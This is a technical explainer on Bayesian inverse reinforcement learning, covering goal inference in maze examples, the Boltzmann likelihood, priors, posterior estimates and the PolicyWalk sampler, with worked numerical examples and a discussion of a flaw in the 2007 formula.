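# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as a baseline for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

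## What does it mean to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer has a record of the behaviour and must infer the reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed assigning a probability to every possible reward function instead of choosing a single best guess. Researchers who develop other methods of inferring goals, especially methods that represent a goal as a logical fact, often compare them with this Bayesian method.

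*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses a maze with doors, keys and three coloured gems. The agent wants one of the gems. Some gems may be behind locked doors, and each key opens one door and is then used up. The agent walks to a key and picks it up. Inferring its goal means using this behaviour to work out which gem it wants.

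Collecting a key is only partial evidence of which gem the agent wants. If the red gem lies in the open, it is now less likely to be the goal, but the agent might still want it and be collecting the key just in case. If the blue and yellow gems are both behind doors, the agent could want either. To work out how much less likely red has become, we need a description of the maze, a definition of wanting a gem, and an assumption about how an agent that wants a gem behaves.

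### The maze as a decision process

The usual description is a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- The **states** cover everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next. The agent's square isn't enough, because standing next to a locked door means one thing with a key in hand and another without. So a state also records which keys the agent holds, which doors are open and which gems are gone. These combinations multiply quickly, and the maze of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has about 100,000 states.
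- The **actions** are the moves open to the agent: take a step, pick something up, unlock a door.
- The **transitions** give the probability T(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this maze every action has one certain result.
- The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value.

Adding a reward function R gives the agent something to optimise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward.

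A goal is an especially simple kind of reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the goal of getting a gem as a logical condition, has(gem), which amounts to a reward of 1 in states where the condition holds and 0 everywhere else (an indicator function). A general reward function on the maze has about 100,000 unknown numbers, while an observer who knows that the agent wants one of three gems only has to divide belief among three candidate goals. However, a bare goal can't express a trade-off, such as how much extra walking the blue gem is worth.

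To connect goals with moves, the observer needs the optimal Q-value, Q\*(s,a): the discounted total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Write V\*(s) for the largest Q-value available in state s. Then

Q\*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V\*(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

The Q-values depend on V\* and V\* depends on the Q-values, so value iteration starts with V at zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. If the goal is the red gem, the episode ends when the agent has it, and γ is 0.9, the first pass changes only the states where the agent holds the red gem, to 1. The second pass sets the states one action away to 0.9, and the third sets the states two actions away to 0.81. The values spread outward by one action per pass until a state n actions from the gem has settled at 0.9^n.

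The agent is now four actions west of the red gem, and the key is further west. If its goal is the red gem, stepping east has a Q-value of 0.9^4 (about 0.66). Stepping west has a Q-value of 0.9^6 (about 0.53) because it adds two actions, the step west and the step back. If its goal is the blue gem, which is ten actions away by way of the key, stepping west has a Q-value of 0.9^10 (about 0.35) and stepping east has one of 0.9^12 (about 0.28). The better move depends on the goal, so the agent's move is evidence about its goal.

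Discounting lets the observer infer something about the agent's goal from how directly it moves. Without discounting, an agent that wandered for an hour before taking the gem would receive the same reward as one that went straight there. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) achieves the same effect by penalising each move until the agent reaches its goal, with penalties for straight and diagonal steps in the ratio 1 to √2.

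### Weighing several explanations

Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, like posting a letter. All three explanations fit what she did, so an observer has to weigh them.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do the weighing:

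P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The prior is the probability of a goal before the observer has seen the agent act. The likelihood is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as observed. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the observer's belief after seeing the behaviour.

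An example with invented numbers shows how each move can change the probability of a goal without proving it or ruling it out. Each of the three gems starts with a prior of one third. An agent that wants the red gem would pick up the key with probability 0.1, and one that wants the blue or yellow gem would do so with probability 0.9. After the agent picks up the key, the posterior is about 5% for red and 47% for each of the others. The agent then walks past the door to the yellow gem, which it would do with probability 0.2 if it wanted yellow, 0.8 if it wanted blue and 0.5 if it wanted red. Blue rises to 76%, yellow falls to 19%, and red stays at about 5%.

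The hard part is specifying the likelihood. Q-values rank the actions but don't determine how often an agent will take the best one. The observer therefore also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's reward produces its behaviour. Bayesian IRL assumes that the agent is more likely to take actions with higher optimal Q-values.

People seem to reason in roughly this way, at least in simple cases. Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a grid with three marked goals and a wall, and asked at various moments which goal the dot was heading for. In some animations the wall had a gap. When the dot went around the wall anyway, viewers quickly rated a goal less likely if the dot could have reached it sooner through the gap. They drew this conclusion from a path the dot didn't take, as the likelihood term requires. The version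 of the model that best fitted the judgements in this experiment let the agent change its goal on the way.

### Where the problem came from

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed this question for control systems such as autopilots. He asked how to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. "Control law" is the engineering term for a policy, and a performance index is a score to minimise, equivalent to a reward with its sign reversed. Kalman solved the problem completely, but only for linear dynamics, a quadratic index and one control variable. Under those conditions, a stable control law is optimal for some index exactly when the "return difference", a measure of feedback's effect on the system, has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency.

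A year later, a NASA contractor report applied the idea to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what a human operator who performs optimally is optimising. They worked backwards from published mathematical models of operators. Their results were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that humans optimise. They also noted, in a problem the field still faces, that *any* control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some performance index if the index can be chosen freely. The inferred objective therefore means little until the observer restricts which objectives count as sensible.

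Russell (1998) gave the problem its modern form in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in various circumstances and of its sensory inputs, along with a model of its environment. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour.

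*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first machine learning algorithms for this problem. It characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, then derives three algorithms. Two are for an observer who knows the whole policy, and the third is for the more realistic case of an observer who has only seen some trajectories. The ambiguity Kalman found arises here too, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic is reasonable, but it returns a single reward function and doesn't show how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir's posterior over reward functions provides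 that information.

Cognitive scientists were meanwhile developing much the same method to explain how people understand each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and then in the 2009 experiments, called this approach inverse planning. The mathematics is close to that of Bayesian IRL. Both model an agent that mostly picks good actions in a decision process, and use Bayes' rule to infer its goals from those actions. Engineers are still working on the problem too. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Kalman and Russell alongside work on automated driving and on robots that move among people.

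### Copying an agent and knowing what it wants

An observer can use IRL for two purposes, which Ramachandran and Amir call apprenticeship learning and reward learning. In apprenticeship learning, the observer watches an expert in order to act well itself, while in reward learning it aims to learn the reward function for its own sake.

A learner can imitate an expert well without identifying the expert's goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which in driving might include speed and distance to the next car. A policy's expected discounted reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. If a learner's totals match the expert's, it gets the same expected reward whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm can therefore come close to the expert's performance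 without recovering the expert's reward function, so good imitation is weak evidence of having found the right goal.

The difference matters when the environment changes. If the key moves to another corner of the maze, a memorised path leads to an empty square, but an observer who knows that the goal is the blue gem can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi point out that, more generally, even a small change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy useless while the reward function remains as useful as before.

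Inferring the goal matters more when the agent is bad at getting what it wants, which makes it important for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes an agent in a maze that uses up every key it can reach and so can never get to the gem it wants. An imitator would make the same mistake. An observer who judged by results might decide that the agent never cared about the gem. A useful helper has to conclude that the agent wanted the gem and planned badly, preferably before the last key is gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems will need to do this with human failures generally, rather than treat a failure as a sign that the person never had the goal. They note that 18-month-old children already offer help to adults whose plans have failed. They also warn that governments and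 security agencies are likely to want the same ability for surveillance.

The agent that wasted its keys is boundedly rational, meaning that it pursues a goal with limited time, memory or computation and so sometimes plans poorly. In the 2021 study, the simulated agent ignores the doors when judging its distance to a gem. Its choices make sense given that shortcut, but they ruin its chances of reaching its goal. There is reason to doubt that Bayesian IRL can infer such an agent's goal correctly, because the method's likelihood rests on Q-values that assume perfect planning from the next step onward.

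Testing a doubt like that one requires an experiment with a baseline, an established method that is given the same task as the new one. Suppose a new algorithm identifies the right gem in seven mazes out of ten. Guessing among three gems would be right about a third of the time, so the algorithm has learned something. But its central idea deserves credit only if a standard method, given the same candidate goals and observed moves, does worse. It also matters why the baseline does worse. If its value iteration never finished, the comparison is mostly about computing time. If its Q-values were right and it still chose the wrong gem, its model of the agent's behaviour is more likely to be at fault.

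## How does Bayesian IRL turn actions into beliefs about rewards?

To apply Bayes' rule to reward functions, an observer needs a prior over them and a likelihood for the agent's actions under each one. Ramachandran and Amir derived the likelihood from a few assumptions about the agent. Their likelihood is still the standard one, but the formula they published for the posterior needs a correction.

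### What the observer assumes

The observer knows every part of the decision process except the reward function, and sees the agent's behaviour as a list of pairs, (s₁,a₁) to (s_k,a_k), each giving a state and the action the agent took there. The unknown rewards, one per state, each lie between −R_max and R_max. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states rather than to actions because behaviour usually carries little information about the value of individual actions, and a model with more unknowns would risk overfitting.

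Bayesian IRL makes two assumptions about the agent. The first is that it tries to maximise its total reward, which excludes an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. The second is that it follows a stationary policy, so its choice depends on its current state and not on the time or earlier events. An agent that has finished learning its task can meet both assumptions, but one that is still learning or changes its mind halfway doesn't.

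With a stationary policy, the probability of the whole record becomes a product:

P(actions | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R).

Bayesian IRL counts each action as separate evidence about the reward, which is reasonable if the agent's mistakes are independent. But if the agent takes the same wrong turn every morning out of habit, the model treats thirty mornings as thirty unrelated mistakes, and the observer becomes very confident in some reward function that makes the turn correct.

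### Boltzmann rationality

Bayesian IRL still needs a model of the probability of a single action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with work in econometrics, explains why the simplest model, in which the agent always takes the best action, fails. Usually exactly one action is best in a given state, so the model can't account for two people in the same state who do different things. A single slip would also have probability zero under the true reward function, and Bayes' rule would then permanently exclude that function.

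Ramachandran and Amir instead let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,a′)), summing over all the actions a′ available in s.

This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, after the physics formula that relates a state's probability to its energy. The function on the right is a softmax. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action.

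The probability of choosing each action depends only on differences between Q-values. The odds of choosing action a over action b are exp(β(Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,b))) to 1, so mistakes that lose a lot of value are much rarer than mistakes that lose little. If a is better by 0.171, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 when β is 1, 2.4 to 1 when β is 5, and 31 to 1 when β is 20.

Ramachandran and Amir justify the exponential only by arguing that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to work with. Economists have a better derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out. Suppose each action carries a small private bonus that the agent can see and the observer can't, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value plus bonus. If the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, then from the observer's point of view the agent's choice probabilities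 are exactly a softmax with β = 1/σ. On this reading, the "slips" are choices the agent makes for reasons the observer doesn't know about, rather than mistakes.

The derivation doesn't quite produce the 2007 formula, though. An agent that gets private bonuses now will expect more later, so its Q-values should include those future bonuses. Rawat and Rust call these "soft" Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir instead use Q\*, which assumes the agent will choose perfectly from the next step onward, even though their likelihood lets it make mistakes at every step. The discrepancy vanishes as β becomes very large and matters most for erratic agents, which have a low β.

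### The part of the formula that can't be dropped

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q\*(s_i,a_i)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s_i,a′))], with one factor for each observed action.

The "∝" sign means that the observer can ignore any factor that is the same for every reward function. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) identifies two such factors. One is the probability of the state transitions, which depends on the environment and not on what the agent wants. The other is the overall probability of the data, which only rescales the posterior so that it sums to 1.

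The sum in the denominator changes with R, because it contains Q-values, which depend on R. Yet Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as (1/Z′) exp(β Σ Q\*(s_i,a_i)) P(R) and treat Z′ as a constant that a sampling algorithm can ignore. Their proof about the speed of sampling also leaves it out.

Without the softmax's denominator, the likelihood changes when the same constant is added to every reward, even though the agent's choices don't. In a task that never ends, adding c to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ), whatever the agent does. In the full softmax, the resulting factor exp(βc/(1−γ)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If the denominator is dropped, this factor multiplies the likelihood once for each observed action. With γ = 0.9, c = 1 and β = 1, each Q-value rises by 10, so two observed actions make the unnormalised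 likelihood larger by a factor of e^20, about 485 million, although they are no better evidence for the shifted rewards than for the original ones.

Raising the reward of any state never lowers an optimal Q-value. Under a uniform prior, the printed formula therefore reaches its maximum when every state has the highest reward allowed, R_max, no matter what the agent did. This reward function makes all behaviour equally good, so it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

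This may only be loose notation. The 2007 paper's formula for a single action has its own normaliser, Z_i, and it is unclear from the paper which version was programmed. But *CWAE-IRL* (2019) repeats the simplified form of the posterior, with a constant in front. Most later work on Bayesian IRL keeps the full softmax, including Bajgar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Anyone who programs the method from the 2007 paper should also keep the full softmax.

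### Five cells in a line

In a small example, cells 1 to 5 lie in a row and the agent starts in cell 3. Its goal is either cell 1 or cell 5, and the observer gives each a prior probability of 0.5. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the goal is cell 1, cell 5 is an ordinary cell that the agent can enter and leave. The agent steps right twice.

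The agent receives the reward on the step that reaches the goal, so that step has a Q-value of 1. An action that leads to the goal in n steps, counting the action itself, has a Q-value of 0.9^(n−1).

| Action | Q-value if the goal is cell 5 | Q-value if the goal is cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In cell 3, step right | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| In cell 3, step left | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| In cell 4, step right | 1 | 0.656 |
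| In cell 4, step left | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With β = 1, if the goal is cell 5, the softmax gives the first step to the right a probability of 0.543 and the second 0.547, and their product is 0.297. If the goal is cell 1, the probabilities are 0.457 and 0.462, and their product is 0.211. The priors are equal, so the posterior for cell 5 is 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.211), or about 0.58.

That is a weak conclusion from an agent that has walked straight to cell 5. With β = 5, the products are 0.506 and 0.094, and belief in cell 5 rises to about 0.84. The agent did exactly the same thing in both cases. The observer's confidence depends heavily on how reliable it assumed the agent to be. (Both figures use only the two moves. An observer who also saw that the trip ended in cell 5 would know the answer.)

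Dropping the denominator changes the result even in this tiny problem. The Q-values of the two steps add up to 1.9 for cell 5 and 1.385 for cell 1. Comparing the exponentials of those sums gives cell 5 a posterior of 0.63 instead of 0.58 when β is 1, and 0.93 instead of 0.84 when β is 5.

The value of β can also be interpreted only once the observer has fixed the scale of the rewards. A reward of 2 on arrival instead of 1 would double every Q-value, which has the same effect as doubling β. Counting the reward one step later, as in the earlier maze calculation, would shrink every Q-value by a tenth, and the posterior for β = 5 would be 0.82.

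Discounting also has the drawback of making early moves on a long journey weak evidence about the goal, even when a person watching would find them informative. Two steps from the goal, the value of moving in the right direction exceeds that of moving in the wrong one by 0.171, but ten steps away the difference is only 0.074. With β = 5 and two possible directions, the modelled probability of the agent moving the wrong way is about 41% at ten steps, compared with 30% at two.

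This example follows the general method. There are five unknown rewards, one per cell, and the prior puts half its probability on (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and half on (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The observer solves one planning problem for each candidate, multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, and normalizes, so it doesn't have to search the space of all reward functions. Bayesian IRL can be used in this form, with three candidate reward functions, for comparison with a method that infers which of three gems an agent wants.

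Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, used such a list for a grid with three goals. They asked some participants to reach a goal and others to show a partner where it was. On trials where one route revealed the goal more clearly than another, the "showing" group took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, and the other group took it 1.05 times. The standard likelihood doesn't account for this difference because it assumes that the agent is only doing the task. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may act differently, in this case in a way that helps the observer.

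### Scoring whole paths instead of single actions

Boltzmann rationality isn't the only way to make good behaviour probable. The best-known alternative comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assign probabilities to whole paths:

P(path | R) ∝ exp(total reward along the path).

This form is exact when each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses an approximation. The method is called maximum entropy because many distributions over paths would reproduce the features of the observed behaviour, such as the miles driven on motorways, and it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further preferences between paths.

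The maximum-entropy and action-based likelihoods give different probabilities even in simple cases. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B. At the start, a driver takes either route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. Under the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. Under the action-based model, the driver has two equally good options at the start and two more at the fork, so route 3 has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. The action-based probabilities change for the trip back from B to A, although the roads are the same.

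This effect is called label bias. Each route is weighed only against the alternatives at each junction, not against all the other routes, so routes with few side turnings get too much probability. As a result, the best policy may not be the most probable one. Soft Q-values remove the problem. If β is 1, two routes of reward r beyond the fork have a combined soft value of log(e^r + e^r), or r + 0.69, and the extra 0.69 makes the driver choose the fork twice as often as route 3.

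Which model is more realistic depends on the routes. If routes 1 and 2 differ by a single block, a driver may well think of them as one option, which would make 50-25-25 a sensible prediction. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 trips. The maximum-entropy model's most probable route overlapped with the actual one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model's. The improvement was statistically significant, but a reader who only needs the most likely route could reasonably ignore it.

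Ziebart and colleagues compute a single best set of reward weights rather than a posterior. But Bayesian IRL can also use their maximum-entropy formula, which Bajgar and colleagues list among its possible likelihoods. The essential difference is therefore in how the two approaches model an agent's actions.

### What each prior expresses

The prior matters more when the unknown is a full list of rewards instead of a short list of goals. Many reward functions will explain the same actions equally well, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir propose five priors.

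- A **uniform** prior treats every value between −R_max and R_max as equally likely. It suits an observer who knows nothing but the range.
- A **Gaussian** prior, a bell curve around zero, expresses the belief that most states have negligible rewards and large ones are rare.
- A **Laplace** prior also centres on zero, but has a sharper peak and fatter tails. It is more tolerant of a few large rewards among many near zero. Under a Laplace prior, a reward of 2 in one state carries the same penalty as a reward of 1 in each of two states. Under a Gaussian prior it carries twice the penalty.
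- A **Beta** prior puts most of the probability near the two ends of the range. Ramachandran and Amir suggest it for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.
- An **Ising** prior, which they borrow from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of similar states. Unlike the other four, it doesn't treat each state's reward as an independent draw.

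Ramachandran and Amir also mention a uniform prior with no limit on the rewards. With the full softmax, this prior can't give a proper posterior in a task that never ends. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the total probability along that direction is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1. The density they print for their Beta prior is symmetric, so under it, half the states on average have rewards in the upper half of the range. An observer who expects one goal among a thousand states would need a lopsided Beta distribution.

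The Ising prior has the form

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states and the second over all states. J controls how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H pushes rewards up or down overall. With the minus sign as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon. A state records facts such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. They reasoned that most facts make no difference to most rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure chest, it doesn't matter whether the door is locked. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors. So knowledge of the domain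 can help a good deal, at least when it is correct, and a baseline with a uniform prior may understate how well Bayesian IRL can perform.

### From a posterior to a single answer

Many uses require a single reward function rather than a distribution. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, and the median has the smallest expected absolute error. A third option is the most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

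Ramachandran and Amir state, without printing a proof, that the algorithm in Ng and Russell's earlier *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns Bayesian IRL's MAP estimate for a Laplace prior if the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. Ng and Russell subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, and the logarithm of a Laplace prior is such a penalty. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this penalty pushes the solution towards rewards in only a few states. The rest of the match is less obvious, because Ng and Russell maximise the margin between the expert's actions and the next best ones, while Ramachandran and Amir's formula adds up the Q-values of the chosen actions. Choi and Kim later showed that Ng and Russell's method for observed trajectories is also a MAP estimate, with a uniform prior and a likelihood that compares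 the expert's value with the best achievable value.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, since the highest peak doesn't represent a posterior with several separate peaks well. They also prove that, for an observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function has the smallest expected policy loss. Policy loss is the value of an optimal policy minus the value of the chosen policy, both under the true reward.

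The proof is short. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards, V^π(s,R) = w(s,π)·R, and the weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. They depend on the policy but not on the rewards. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

E[V^π(s,R)] = w(s,π)·E[R].

The right-hand side is the value of π under the mean reward function. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value in every state. The other term in the loss, the value of the best policy for the true reward, doesn't depend on π, so this policy also has the lowest expected loss. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) still cites this result as the reason to use the mean.

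In the earlier gem example, the posterior after two observations was 76% for blue, 19% for yellow and 5% for red. The mean reward function therefore assigns 0.76 to the blue gem, 0.19 to the yellow and 0.05 to the red. It matches none of the candidates and is wrong as a description of what the agent wants, but it works well as a guide for a helper who can fetch only one gem. With γ = 0.9, the helper should fetch blue rather than yellow unless yellow is at least 14 steps nearer.

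Ramachandran and Amir claim the theorem for every p-norm, meaning every p-norm way of combining the losses of different states into one number, but their argument covers only the plain sum. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely and the agent faces a separate choice in each of two rooms. In each room, the safer option loses 1 if it is wrong, and the alternative loses 1.1 if it is wrong. If the two safer options are wrong under different reward functions, exactly one of them is always wrong, so the largest loss is always 1. If the agent switches to the alternative in one room, its two choices are either both right or both wrong, so the largest loss is either 0 or 1.1, with an average of 0.55. An observer who wants to minimize the expected largest loss should therefore switch in one room, although the safer option is better in both rooms under the mean reward function.

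Choi and Kim raise a more practical objection, that the optimal policy for the posterior mean can contradict the observed behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states in which one action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to move right. The observer sees it do so in every state and has to infer the two end rewards, which it knows to lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses to stay in the first state, while the MAP estimate gives the correct policy.

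This happens because the mean averages over all the reward functions, including many that conflict with the behaviour. Choi and Kim's priors were bell curves centred on the true rewards, but they were so wide that, once cut off at 0 and 1, they average about 0.47 and 0.54 and hardly distinguish the two ends. With so little evidence, the mean stayed close to the middle. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the observer believes the agent makes mistakes. If the agent may have made a mistake, a policy that contradicts one of its actions can be a sensible hedge. If the observer knows that the agent never makes mistakes, the likelihood should have used a much higher β.

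Choi and Kim also compared the posterior mean with the MAP estimate on larger grids, using the same likelihood for both. With a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true reward weights in all four settings where both methods ran, but its policy lost more value than the MAP estimate's in three of them. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate's policy was better in all four, by margins from 0.09 to 2.05. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the exact posterior mean for an agent that behaves as the likelihood assumes. Choi and Kim's demonstrator always followed an optimal policy, and they approximated the mean by averaging a limited number of random samples.

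## How is the posterior computed, and how large a problem can it handle?

Solving one planning problem per candidate works for a short list of goals, but when the reward of every state is unknown, there are far too many reward functions to check. Even if each reward could take only ten values, a grid of 100 cells would have 10^100 possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of sampling methods. Their algorithm moves through the space of reward functions so that, in the long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. Averaging the reward functions it visits estimates the posterior mean.

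Most of the computation goes into evaluating each reward function the sampler tries. The Boltzmann likelihood uses optimal Q-values, and changing the reward of one state can change the Q-values in every state from which the agent can reach it. Each new reward function is therefore a new planning problem, and a sampler may have to try thousands of reward functions.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves effort by reusing the previous plan. It moves between the points of a grid in reward space, with spacing δ, and keeps track of the optimal policy for its current reward function. It starts from a random reward function, finds the optimal policy for it, and then repeats four steps:

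1. **Propose.** Pick a neighbouring grid point at random, which changes one state's reward by δ.
2. **Test.** Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards, and check whether any state now has a better action than the one the policy chooses.
3. **Repair.** If so, run policy iteration from the old policy. Policy iteration computes a policy's values, switches to better actions wherever there are any, and repeats until there are none.
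4. **Accept or reject.** Divide the posterior probability of the new reward function by that of the current one. Move to the new one with this probability, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.

The test takes little computation because a fixed policy's values are weighted sums of the rewards. Repairing the policy usually takes little computation too, because a small change in the rewards tends to leave most of the policy intact. The acceptance rule uses only a ratio of probabilities, so the sampler never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1.

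For example, suppose that reaching either end of the row of five cells ends the trip, with a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0.95 in cell 1. In cell 3, the optimal policy steps right, which is worth 0.9, rather than left, which is worth 0.855. PolicyWalk proposes raising the reward of cell 1 to 1.05. Stepping left from cell 3 would then be worth 0.945, so the current policy is no longer optimal there, and PolicyWalk changes that one action. The observer has seen the agent step right from cell 3 and again from cell 4. With β = 5, the probability of those two steps is 0.40 under the current rewards and 0.30 under the proposed ones. With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk accepts the proposal with probability 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

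### When sampling is provably fast

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a problem with N states and a uniform prior, the PolicyWalk sampler gets within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. The proof requires the largest allowed reward, R_max, to shrink in proportion to 1/N.

The condition comes from an existing theorem about random walks on a grid, which guarantees fast sampling if the logarithm of the probability is nearly concave, roughly meaning that it has a single hill. The bound on the number of steps contains the factor e^(2b), where b measures how far the logarithm is from being concave. Ramachandran and Amir show that b is at most 2βN·R_max/(1−γ). If R_max shrinks like 1/N, this is a constant. If R_max stays at 1, then with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, ten states already give a factor of e^400, which is useless as a guarantee. (The proof also assumes that the observer has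 seen no more actions than there are states, or at least not many more. Restoring the missing softmax denominator changes only the constants.)

The observer can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy, so Ramachandran and Amir call the condition "not really a restriction". But dividing every reward by N while β stays fixed has the same effect as dividing β by N, which makes the agent look less reliable and its actions less informative.

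Dividing the rewards by the number of states weakens the inference, as the two-candidate version of the five-cell example shows. With β = 5, the observer's belief in cell 5 after two steps to the right was 0.84. Dividing the rewards by 5 lowers it to 0.58, the same as for β = 1. Multiplying the rewards by 5 afterwards restores their scale but leaves the belief at 0.58. The effect is stronger in larger problems. With 1,000 states, R_max = 0.001, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the model makes the best action in a state at most 1.02 times as probable as the worst. The observer could compensate by multiplying β by N, but then b grows with N again and the guarantee no longer holds. PolicyWalk may still work well outside the theorem's condition, but the theorem is no reason to expect it.

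### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a normal distribution. They simulated two imperfect agents. One used Q-learning, which learns the values of actions by trial and error, and stopped when it was reasonably close to the optimal policy. The other maximised its total reward over only the next k steps, with k set slightly below the horizon of the task.

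Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior estimated the true rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. In a 16-state problem, Ramachandran and Amir also found that the distribution of sampled rewards was very similar to that of the randomly generated rewards that had led to the same behaviour.

Neither agent chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, so the method evidently works despite some departure from its assumptions. But both agents were nearly optimal by design, so the results provide little evidence about how well it works for agents that plan badly. The paper also reports no running times, which makes it unclear how practical the method was with 1,000 states. How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, considered it too inefficient for even moderately large problems.

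### Reducing the planning

How and Michini infer rewards only for states similar to those the agent visited. If all the observed behaviour took place in one corner of a large space, it may contain almost no information about the opposite corner. They report that this method converges substantially faster than the original and finds solutions that are as good. The observer has to choose the similarity measure carefully, because a state the agent avoided can also be informative. If an agent keeps detouring around a cell, the cell probably has a low reward.

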